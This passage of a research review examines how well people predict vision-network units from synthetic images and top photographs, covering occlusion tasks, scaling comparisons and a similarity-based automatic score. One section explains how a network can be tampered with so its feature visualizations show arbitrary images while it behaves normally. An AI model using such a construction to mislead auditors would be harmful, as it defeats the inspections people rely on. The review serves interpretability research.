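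These differences varied widely even though every query photograph came from the very top of the unit's activation range, and people did better when the differences were larger. For participants with synthetic references, the rank correlation between difference size and performance was 0.49 in the pooling branch but only 0.05 in the 3×3 branch. People without references also did better on pooling trials with larger differences (rank correlation 0.43). Part of the improvement therefore comes from photographs in which the important region is obvious anyway, rather than from a better understanding of the unit.

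### Too little information, or too blunt a test

These results could mean that people learn little about causes from the displays, or that they learn a lot but covering part of the image with a large square is too imprecise a test to show it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, noting that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that matters.

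In the example of the dog's eyes, a square that covers 16 percent of the picture will usually hide much of the face as well. A participant who learned from the synthetic images that only the eyes matter and one who believes the unit responds to whole faces will both correctly choose the copy in which the head is visible. The task can therefore distinguish the head from the hind legs but seldom the eyes from the rest of the face, which is the sort of distinction that synthetic images are supposed to make clear.

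The size of the square cannot explain everything, however. If it were the only problem, people should do much better wherever the two squares have very different effects, and in the 3×3 branch they hardly did. The blurred references are also hard to square with the idea that the displays simply lack information. They isolate the most important region of nine photographs, using a window of exactly the same size as the covering square, and people still scored 66 percent. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in applying what one has seen to a new photograph. Someone can look at nine sharp regions of fur, grass and shadow without being able to tell what they have in common or where it appears in a tenth picture. (Blurring may also have removed context that people need, and these participants took the longest to answer.)

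A later study found that the placement of the squares can make the task easy even without an explanation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, which introduced a method called MACO, describes a pilot with 42 people that placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. The units came from the output layer, so each stood for a class such as broccoli or hot dog. Participants who saw no references were right 83 percent of the time, which left little room for an explanation to improve the score. The square that lowered the activation least had often landed on the background, so participants only had to choose the copy in which the object was visible.

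The score without references therefore ranges from 60 to 83 percent depending on the units and photographs, so an accuracy on this task means little unless a group without references has done the same trials. The 2021 experiment showed that, for randomly chosen units inside InceptionV1, synthetic images did not help people find the important region of a photograph any better than ordinary photographs did. It is still unknown whether synthetic images help with finer distinctions, and testing that would require covers cut to the shape of an eye or an ear.

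### How a synthetic image can mislead

People can learn about a unit from a synthetic image only if the image reflects what the unit does with real photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* shows that networks can be built to behave normally on photographs while their synthetic images show whatever the builder wants.

Their first construction starts with two existing units, one that responds to feathers (F) and one that responds to doughnuts (D). They add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimization. In simplified form, the rest of the circuit is

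B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is pushed down to zero and A equals F. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers. During optimization E is 0, so C drops to zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent then follows the doughnut unit, and the finished picture shows a doughnut. The classifier's job is easy, because the optimization starts from noise and its images never look like photographs along the way. It was right on 99.49 percent of test images.

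The researchers gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could shuffle the synthetic images among the units or make the images show the Mona Lisa.

A second construction doesn't need a classifier. It adds a term to each unit that is zero for every natural activation and becomes nonzero only when the activation goes far beyond the natural range, as it does for fully optimized images. In one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, this made the synthetic images of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

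Both constructions require someone to tamper with the network, so they are not evidence of how often ordinary units mislead people. They matter most to an auditor inspecting a network that somebody else built. But they show that normal behaviour on photographs does not guarantee an informative synthetic image. The mismatch that the same researchers found between synthetic and natural images in an unaltered InceptionV1 is a milder version of this problem.

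They also prove a more general limit. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a unit f its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. They now have to predict f(x) for a new input. They can always guess the midpoint, which is never off by more than

(f_max − f_min)/2

According to the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any method, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes for which the method is wrong by at least this much on some input. For example, if a function of one variable only rises, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, its value at x = 0.5 could still be 0.01 or 0.99. The result holds for neural networks in general, even if the task is only to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

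The proof concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and real units may be much easier to predict than the functions it uses. People also make assumptions, such as that similar pictures will produce similar activations, and the high scores with extreme photographs suggest that such assumptions often work. The proof shows why they still need testing. Better image quality cannot remove the limit as long as the image shows only what activates the unit most. A set of top photographs has much the same weakness, since it too comes from one end of the unit's range. The researchers recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them.

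### Tests of newer synthetic images

Two of the newer methods for making synthetic images have been tested with people on a version of the covering task. After its pilot, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* kept one square over the region that mattered most for the class. It moved the other onto a different object in the photograph, or another part of the same object, so that people could no longer succeed just by avoiding the background. Each participant judged 19 classes in three networks, for a total of 57 trials, and saw either MACO images, images from the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or no synthetic images.

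The MACO images about doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no references. When the researchers left out a mask that fades the unimportant areas, the images raised the odds by a factor of 2.5, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Doubling the odds would take someone from being right 60 percent of the time to 75 percent.

The reported effects imply that the older images raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.3 compared with no references, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2021 experiment, the increase from 60 to 67 percent corresponds to a factor of 1.35. Both studies are therefore compatible with older synthetic images helping slightly, even though one found a small benefit and the other found no significant benefit.

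The improvement with MACO is the best evidence so far that better synthetic images can help people predict the effect of covering something. Its main limitation is that the experiment tested output units. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the synthetic image only has to look for broccoli in the photograph, but a unit in the middle of a network may respond to something nobody has a name for. Natural-looking images also have a drawback. When the researchers removed the random cropping and noise that MACO uses, the optimized activation in one network more than doubled, but the images looked less like photographs of the class. They point out that a synthetic image may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something odd.

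Görgün and colleagues did test inner units, using the covering task to compare their method, VITAL, with the two earlier ones. Forty-two people did the task for nine units of ResNet-50. They were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the older method. These percentages would fit exactly if each person gave three answers per method, for 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be only eight answers.

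The difference between the 67 percent from 2021 and this 87 percent doesn't show that people have become better at reading the same kind of synthetic image, because the network, the units and the photographs were all different. Görgün and colleagues also report no group without references. In the MACO pilot, people had already scored 83 percent on output units without references, so most of the 87 percent could come from the photographs themselves. The ranking of the three methods is more informative than the scores.

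In their larger study, 58 people instead rated how well a synthetic image matched a class name, or how well it matched the photographic patches that most activate an inner unit. They also described other synthetic images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three measures. However, the ratings for inner units are weak evidence of understanding, because VITAL builds its images to have the same internal statistics as such patches. A close match shows that the method achieved its aim, but doesn't show whether anyone can use the image to predict what activates the unit.

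VITAL may also help with polysemantic units. It can sort a unit's top patches into groups and make a separate image for each group. For one channel, this produced one image of a mattress and another of a racing car. Nobody has tested whether people who see both images make better predictions than people who see one muddled image. Görgün and colleagues also did not compare VITAL with natural exemplars.

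### Where a feature activates and what activates it

The covering task determines the right answer by actually changing the image. Many displays instead highlight the region where the unit's activation is highest, so viewers may assume that this region caused the activation. Research on dictionary directions in vision models shows that this assumption can be wrong.

The models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each. Their attention layers pass information between all the patches, so by the later layers the numbers for one patch can depend heavily on something at the other end of the image. A sparse autoencoder trained on these numbers gives each feature a separate activation at every patch, and researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where its activation is highest.

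Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they named "Despair" in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In one picture, the feature's activation peaks on a patch of background floor. When they traced the activation back through the network to the input, a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image contributed most. They report that the feature activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

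Tracing of this kind relies on approximations, so Han and colleagues checked it with the reverse of the covering task. They started with a blank image and put back patches of the original one at a time, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. Across the layers they tested, it returned faster when they began with the patches the tracing had picked out than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active. Even features that activate on the thing they seem to represent showed a modest gain. Images with only a few patches restored look unnatural, but this limitation applies to both orderings.

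The researchers checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how common the problem is. Features whose activation appeared away from its cause were rare before layer 9 but became more common in later layers, reaching about 14 percent in layer 22. That figure comes from one model and depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a mismatch. It suggests that the highlighted patch is a fair guide for most features but misleading for a sizeable minority, especially the abstract ones. The study had no participants, so it doesn't show whether people predict a feature's activation better when they see the patches that cause it.

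This affects how to interpret tests that score people or models on predicting where a feature activates. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) uses such a score for vision features. A language model reads captions of image patches and their activations, then writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the activation of every patch in other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. For the "Despair" feature, an explanation that mentions spilled pills would lead to high predictions on the pills and low ones on the floor. It would score lower on the picture described above, even though it correctly names part of what activates the feature.

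## Less extreme test images and a comparison of nine models

The high scores for natural exemplars all come from units of a single network, InceptionV1, and from photographs at the very ends of a unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues to test nine networks, and repeated it for two of them with less extreme queries. With natural exemplars, people were right in about 80 percent of trials for every network, whatever its size or age. Accuracy fell sharply with the less extreme queries.

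### How the comparison worked

The researchers had two reasons to think that larger networks, or networks trained on more data, might have clearer units. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on things in an image that people also notice. A larger network has more units, which should reduce the need for superposition.

The nine networks differ in four respects:

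- size, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters, the numbers that training sets, to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million;
- architecture, with the convolutional networks ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 as well as the vision transformer ViT-B;
- training data, because ResNet-50 and ViT-B each appear in an ordinary version, trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs, and a CLIP version, trained on 400 million images with captions;
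- robustness, because a further ResNet-50 had training that helps it resist adversarial examples.

For each network, the researchers drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, until they had 84 units. (Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually contain more of them.) They had decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks would matter in practice. In a pilot, accuracy varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, and from this they calculated that they needed at least 86 units per network. They also wanted 30 answers per unit and 40 main trials per participant, so they settled on 84 units, which gives a whole number of participants:

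84 × 30 / 40 = 63

The 30 answers for a unit cover ten pairs of query photographs, each judged by three people. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and got feedback after every trial.

Careless clicking is unlikely to explain poor scores, because the quality checks were strict. Only workers with a long record of approved tasks could take part, and they had to get at least four of five very easy catch trials right. The researchers also rejected people who rushed, took far too long, or nearly always chose the query in the same position. Of 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, 76,000 passed. Another 10,570 were excluded only because the worker had already taken part.

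The researchers released the responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI, 2023). It contains each person's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the query and reference images for 767 units. The researchers hoped others would use it to build software that estimates how well people would do on a unit. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

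### No gain from scale

An accuracy of 80 percent becomes 0.6 when rescaled to discount guessing. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest.

Better classifiers did not have more predictable units either. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but people's accuracy with natural exemplars showed no relation to it. With synthetic images, people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks. How closely a network's decisions resembled those of people also made no difference, which weakens one of the two reasons for expecting scale to help.

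This is good evidence against a large gain. With a standard deviation of 15 points among units, the difference between two networks has a standard error of

15 × √(2/84) ≈ 2.3 points

so a true gain of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. But the newest networks came out lower than GoogLeNet, which makes even a small gain from modern designs rather unlikely.

The comparison is less informative about the effect of size alone because the models differ in other ways. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but it also has different building blocks. The CLIP versions differ from the ordinary ones in both training task and amount of training data. The researchers also sampled units from different kinds of layer. They took GoogLeNet's from the last layers of its Inception modules, the vision transformers' from their feedforward layers, and the other networks' from a broader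 range, including layers that only normalize values. The range of model sizes is also narrow. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters already existed, but its developers had not released it. Given the trend in their results, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel thought that testing more models was unlikely to change the overall result drastically.

Later work mostly agrees with these findings. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the comparison, extended it to 835 networks, and again ranked GoogLeNet first. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of explanation, which marks the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* has since challenged comparing networks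 by raw accuracy on this task.

In the CLIP networks, units in later layers were more predictable than units in early ones, which the averages also don't show. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and people's accuracy was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.64 for the CLIP ViT-B, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the ordinary versions. Training on a very large dataset may make units in later layers easier to predict and those in early layers harder, which would leave the average over all layers nearly unchanged.

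People's accuracy varied much more between units within one network than between networks. The researchers looked for simple properties that would explain this variation. Whether a unit responds at one spot in the image or all over it made little difference. They also expected units that seldom activate to be easier to predict, because such units might respond to something very specific. They found no strong relationship overall, although the correlation between accuracy on a unit and the share of images that leave its whole channel inactive reached 0.34 in DenseNet-201 and 0.40 in the CLIP ResNet-50.

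### Synthetic images for other networks

Researchers had developed the usual method for making synthetic images largely on GoogLeNet, and its settings did not work well on other networks. The best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used software to choose them for each unit. The software kept optimizing until progress levelled off, and it searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the synthetic images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph did. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because the only published method that produced intelligible images for them relied on adding large amounts of noise, which amounts to a random search.

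In all seven remaining networks, people did worse with synthetic images than with natural exemplars. The advantage of natural exemplars that Borowski and colleagues had found in InceptionV1 therefore extends to other networks.

The robust ResNet-50 resists adversarial examples, so it has fewer quirks for gradient ascent to exploit and its synthetic images should look cleaner. People were substantially more accurate with its synthetic images than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly more accurate than with those from every other network except GoogLeNet. The problems with synthetic images are therefore partly due to the network that produces them, but natural exemplars were still far more helpful even for the robust network.

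Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when people used synthetic images. People were right more often when they felt sure for almost all of the networks when they used natural exemplars, but for at most two of the seven when they used synthetic images.

### Moving the queries inwards

All of these scores come from the easiest version of the task. The researchers ranked ImageNet's training photographs by how strongly they activate a unit, then drew the strongly activating references from the top 180 and the strongly activating queries from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating references and queries in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

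A repeat of the experiment with ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50 used strongly activating query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. The weakly activating queries apparently came from the corresponding low percentiles, the 1st, 5th and 15th. The reference images still came from the extremes, so people had the same kind of explanation at every level and only the query images changed.

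The table shows roughly how large these steps are. Its last column illustrates this with the approximate distance between the two queries in standard deviations, assuming that activations follow a bell curve.

| Level | Strongly activating query | Photographs per million that activate the unit more | Distance between the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | about 200 | 7.1 |
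| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000 | 2.1 |

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel show the resulting accuracies in a chart and do not state them as numbers. With natural exemplars, they describe a stark drop at the 99th percentile already, and accuracy fell further at the harder levels. They tested synthetic images only for the ordinary ResNet-50 and only at the 95th percentile, where accuracy came close to chance. (The first version of the paper had no test at the 99th percentile and called the 95th "medium". The final version calls it "hard", but still has a sentence saying that synthetic images were not tested at the hard level.)

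Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at all levels. Accuracy fell just as fast for those 63 alone, so the change of units does not explain the drop.

Moving to the 99th percentile takes the query from around 200th place in a million photographs to 10,000th. The researchers call this a small step, and the query does still activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of photographs do. But the step looks small only in comparison with the whole range. *Don't trust your eyes* also points out that the earlier experiments did not test most of that range.

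Even the very hard level is easier than a test with randomly chosen photographs would be. If activations followed a bell curve, only about one in seven random pairs would differ as much in activation as the two queries at that level.

### Two readings of the drop

Some of the drop is probably due to the two queries having closer activations when both are moved inwards. This could make the choice harder even for someone who understands the unit well, and larger differences in activation had tended to help people in the covering task of Zimmermann and colleagues. The drop may also mean that people learn from the references what extreme photographs look like and little about the rest.

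An experiment could separate the two explanations by moving the pair of queries along the bell curve while keeping the distance between them fixed. For example, a query from just below the references and one from the 93rd percentile are about as far apart as the very hard pair. If people did well on this pair and badly on the very hard one, distance could not explain the difference in performance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did not run such an experiment.

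Some evidence suggests that the photographs themselves become less similar to the references as the queries become less extreme. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a simple rule that picks whichever query looks more like one of the strongly activating references. This rule also made more mistakes with less extreme queries. Because it has no access to the queries' activations, only the way the photographs look can explain the change.

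### Why an easy unit may not stay easy

Accuracy fell for almost every unit on the harder queries, but the size of the drop had little to do with how easy the unit had been at first. If units lose 15 points on average regardless of where they start, one that began at 95 percent will usually still be ahead of one that began at 70. But two units that both began at 95 percent could fall to 90 and 60, and their initial scores would not predict which one falls further.

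Chance accounts for some of this. With 30 answers, the score of a unit whose true accuracy is 80 percent has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Some of the units at the top of the easy ranking were also there partly by luck, and would probably have scored lower in a second test of the same difficulty.

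Less extreme queries can also separate units that are equally easy to predict at the extremes. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of roughly equal size, so each contains about 0.1 percent of the photographs. If a unit responds very strongly to beagles, the references and the easy queries will all show beagles, and people will score nearly 100 percent. But about ten categories' worth of photographs rank above the 99th percentile, so a query from that point will show something else, such as a different hound or a brown handbag. A unit that responds to orange is more likely to stay easy. Its top photographs are almost entirely orange, but orange things turn up in every category, so a photograph at the 95th percentile may still contain a good deal of the colour.

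*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for automatically describing units in words, found this kind of difference. Its developers took the units that seemed most interpretable in two networks and sampled images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of each unit's range. The descriptions tended to match the top 0.1 percent well, but many images from the top 1 and 5 percent showed quite different things, only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of colours and other simple properties continued to match better than descriptions of objects. The developers suggest that the image collection did not contain enough examples of each object, much as with the beagles. They inspected only selected units and tested no participants, but their findings fit the human results well.

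### Whether the harder test is fair

The harder task may seem unfair if a unit responds to different things at the top of its range and further down. Suppose beagles activate the unit at around 10 and everything else activates it at between 0 and 3. A histogram of its activations would have a large hump on the left and a small, separate one on the right. The reference images would come from the small hump and the query images from the large one.

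Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel raise this objection themselves. They reply that the activations they plotted form a hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the end. They expect the unit to behave similarly on the harder queries and the easy ones, since both belong to the same hump.

This answers the objection only in part. The plots show 15 random units from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder tests used ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. A separate peak made up of 0.1 percent of the photographs would also be hard to see in a plot of all of them. And a single hump can contain several kinds of behaviour, because two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one hump if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. A polysemantic unit that responds somewhat more strongly to cats than to the fronts of cars could therefore have a smooth distribution, with mostly cats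 at the top and more and more cars below.

Even if the objection explains the drop, the drop still matters, because researchers who label a unit from its top images seldom say that the label applies only to the top 0.1 percent. If the unit responds to something else at the 95th percentile, the label is incomplete, and people's failure to predict the unit's activation there is evidence of that.

### What top examples describe

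Top exemplars mostly help people predict which other photographs will activate the unit extremely. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding similar images, but it is a poor basis for judging what the unit contributes to the network, because the next layer also receives moderate activations. If, out of a million photographs, 200 activate a unit at 10 and 150,000 activate it at 2, the first group's activations add up to 2,000 and the second's to 300,000. The effect on the network's final answers need not follow these totals, since a single large activation can decide a case that many small ones would not. But someone who has seen only the 200 photographs has no information about most of what the unit passes on to the next layer.

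Photographs from further down the activation range might supply some of the missing information, as they did for the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel always took the references from the extremes, so their experiments don't show whether people would do better on the harder queries if some of the nine references came from the 99th or 95th percentile too.

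## Predicting human answers from image similarity

Testing units with people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released their participants' answers, hoping somebody would build software to predict them. The best software so far compares pictures, and it predicts how well people will do on a unit about as accurately as the noise in the human data allows. Researchers can therefore run the two-photograph task cheaply on any number of units. The software's success also raises a doubt about the task, because the software uses only how the photographs look.

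### A first attempt

In 2023, Klindt and colleagues had a program take the test by picking the query that looked more like one of the strongly activating references, ignoring the minimally activating ones. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which runs two images through an image classifier, compares their activations in several layers and combines the differences into one number.

They checked how often the program and the participants chose the same photographs for four layers of ResNet-50. Agreement was best in the two earlier layers, where the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was worse in the later layers, perhaps because people recognize what a photograph shows. A close-up of a dog and a photograph of a dog across a lawn have little colour or texture in common, but a person looking for dogs will match them at once.

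The program's accuracy also often reached the maximum, so it was little help in distinguishing easier units from harder ones. Klindt and colleagues therefore preferred a simpler measure, the average similarity among the five photographs that activate a unit most. It involves no query, so it doesn't test any prediction.

### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

The Machine Interpretability Score of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel is the later and more accurate method. It uses both sets of references and a newer similarity measure, DreamSim. DreamSim turns each image into a vector using several vision networks, which its developers fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. The similarity f of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

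The calculation begins with the average similarity of a query q to the nine references in a set E:

s(q, E) = (1/9) · Σₑ f(q, e)

Let E₊ be the strongly activating references and E₋ the minimally activating ones. For each query, the next step is to work out how much closer it is to the first set than to the second. The correct query is q₊ and the wrong one is q₋:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

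The difference between these differences becomes a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋)/0.16), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different queries and references.

Here is one trial with made-up similarities:

| Query | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to minimally activating references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
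| Correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

The difference of differences is 0.25 − (−0.07) = 0.32. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2, and σ(2) is 0.88.

The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, as does the formula in the preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). But multiplication cannot have produced the published results. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the difference of differences cannot exceed 4, and σ(0.16 × 4) is only 0.65, while the easiest units average 0.99. In the example above, multiplication would give 0.51, barely better than guessing. With division, a score of 0.99 requires a difference of about 0.74, which is possible. Judging from this arithmetic alone, the constant is probably a divisor.

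Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose the constant so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as human accuracy. They set it using only 5 percent of the units that people had judged, or about 38 of 767. The constant stretches or compresses the scale but doesn't change which query scores higher, so tuning it could do little to fit the scores to the human data.

The score averages probabilities, whereas Klindt and colleagues counted correct choices. A correct choice by a narrow margin therefore adds much less to the score than one by a wide margin, which helps to distinguish between units on which the program would always choose correctly.

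The formula also covers answers reached by elimination. Suppose the correct query resembles both sets of references equally, so that Δ₊ is 0, but the wrong query is closer to the minimally activating set by 0.16. Then p is σ(1), or 0.73. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants described reasoning by elimination.

With averages and cosines, the whole comparison reduces to a single product. If v₊ and v₋ are the vectors of the two queries, scaled to length 1, and m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the scaled vectors in the two reference sets, then

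Δ₊ − Δ₋ = (v₊ − v₋) · (m₊ − m₋)

The second bracket is the direction from a typical minimally activating photograph to a typical strongly activating one. The answer is correct if the direction from the wrong query to the correct one is roughly the same. The unit affects the answer only by determining which photographs go into each set.

### How closely the score matches people

Across the nine networks that people had judged, the average score and average human accuracy correlate at 0.98. The comparison has 14 data points because two of the networks appear in several conditions, apparently including those with less extreme queries. The conditions differ so much in difficulty that they are easy to rank, which makes the high correlation less impressive. Two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, do just as well on these averages, at 0.98 and 0.99. Even with synthetic reference images and no change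 to the settings, the correlation across networks is 0.95.

Predicting differences between individual units is harder. There the correlation is about 0.5 with LPIPS, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim. Each unit's human score comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect predictor would not reach 1. The highest correlation it could expect is

r = √(1 − noise variance / total variance)

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated this ceiling at 0.82 by simulating people's answers 1,000 times, which would mean that DreamSim accounts for nearly all the real differences between units. But the ceiling depends on how much the units differ. In the pilot for the comparison of nine networks, the standard deviation between units was 15 points. With a sampling error of 7 points, the formula gives a ceiling of √(1 − 49/225), or about 0.88. By that estimate, the score would account for roughly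 four fifths of the real differences, which is still a lot for a method with one adjustable number.

All of this human data existed before the researchers designed the score, so they also made predictions about untested units. In GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, they picked the 42 of these units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The highest scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the usual task with these units.

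People were most accurate on the units with the highest scores and least accurate on those with the lowest. Their accuracy on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between. The correlation for the new units was 0.85, although sampling only extremes tends to produce a higher correlation than sampling at random. People's accuracy in each group also came close to the predicted level, which is more impressive. If the score had only captured quirks of the old data, accuracy in both new groups should have been closer to that of the random units.

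### Seventy million units

One GPU can usually score all the units in a network in less than an hour. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, nearly all from one public library. The earlier study cost at least $12,000 for 767 units, and at that rate, testing as many units with people would have cost more than a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores range only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The averages differ mainly because of the worst units, since the best units score about equally well, with the 95th percentile near 0.95 in most networks. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores fall into two groups. The larger group is distributed much like the scores in other networks, while the smaller lies just above 0.5 and consists of units for which comparing images hardly helps. Much of the difference between networks' averages may come from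 how many such units they contain.

Scores also vary with a layer's position in the network. They start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise steadily and fall again in the last tenth. Wider layers tend to score higher, which fits the idea of superposition. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and score is 0.94, but the researchers calculated it from only five group averages, and they note that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

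Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tend to score lower. The correlation is −0.50 in the paper's text and −0.54 in its chart, so accuracy accounts for 25 to 30 percent of the variation. The human study had found no relation for natural exemplars, but it tested only nine networks, too few to reliably detect a correlation of this size.

A similar pattern appeared while the researchers trained a single ResNet-50. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first of 100 passes through the training photographs, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while classification accuracy kept rising. The researchers hypothesize that the network first learns simple detectors, because even a colour is a useful hint (blue makes a fish more likely), and later replaces them with complex detectors that people find harder to understand. Architecture could also explain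 some of the relation across networks, because layers that only normalize values score lower than convolutional ones, and newer designs often use different kinds of normalization from older ones.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports no significant relation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and how well people understand its dictionary directions, and concludes that the two are largely independent. But it compares only six networks, so a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in size to be significant. Its three correlations are −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48, close to what Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found with 835 networks. Because the tasks and the kind of unit were different, these results only loosely support a negative relation, but they aren't evidence against one.

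### What the two-photograph task measures

The score is useful for predicting which units people will find easy. A researcher can screen a whole network in an hour and reserve human participants for the cases that need them. The method also works with less extreme queries, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed one version at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It could therefore trace how predictability falls along a unit's whole range, which the human experiments have sampled at only a few points. The resulting curve would need to be checked separately against human answers, because the test with new participants used only extreme queries.

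This match is a reason to be cautious about treating human accuracy as a measure of understanding. The formula doesn't use the unit's weights or the size of its activations. Two units with the same photographs at both ends of their range therefore get the same score, even if they respond very differently to everything in between. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no strong relationship between human accuracy and properties of the activations themselves, such as how sparse they are, but the similarity of the photographs explains most of that accuracy.

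Participants see the same twenty photographs that the formula uses, and neither uses the weights. But a person can form a hypothesis, such as "floppy ears", and check each query against it, whereas the formula only averages similarities. If averaging similarities is enough to predict how well people do, high accuracy isn't evidence that they formed a hypothesis. The task may simply measure how much a unit's strongly activating photographs resemble one another and differ from the minimally activating ones.

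That doesn't prove that the participants only compared pictures. If a unit responds to one obvious thing, its photographs will look alike, and people will also easily work out what that thing is. Comparing pictures and identifying the thing would then succeed and fail on the same units. The correlation of 0.80 is between averages for each unit, which can agree even if people and the formula make mistakes on different trials. Klindt and colleagues compared individual choices and found moderate agreement at best, but they used the weaker similarity measure.

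Judging similarity as DreamSim does also takes a good deal of knowledge. Its vectors come from networks that have learned to recognize objects, and people's judgements have shaped them further. Some of those networks may contain detectors much like the units being tested. So "people go by similarity" can mean anything from matching shades of brown to recognizing that two very different photographs both show musical instruments.

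Trials where the two strategies give different answers would help to tell them apart. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and its reference images show several zebras, a striped shirt and a pedestrian crossing. The queries are a striped parasol, which activates the unit strongly, and a brown horse on grass, which doesn't. The horse might well have the higher overall similarity because it looks like the zebras, but a person who has noticed the stripes will choose the parasol. If people did much better than the formula on many such trials, they would have to be using more than overall similarity.

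The covering task comes closest to this among the experiments so far, because general resemblance helps only a little when both queries are copies of the same photograph. Reference images improved accuracy only slightly in that task. This fits the idea that people mostly form a general impression of what activates a unit, although the large square may also have kept them from showing some of what they knew.

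Resemblance to the example images is enough to predict which of two extreme photographs activates a unit more, but not to predict how the activation would change if, for example, a dog in the photograph had pointed ears.

### Scoring units without a prediction

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel would like researchers to train networks for a high score, and they suggest looking for a version of the score that gradient-based training can use. However, the units of their ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of them depend heavily on colour. People may well be able to predict such units, but the network cannot yet classify anything. The score then peaked after one pass through the training photographs. Training for the score alone could therefore favour a network full of colour detectors. The researchers warn that a network might score very well while how it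 reaches its decisions remains obscure.

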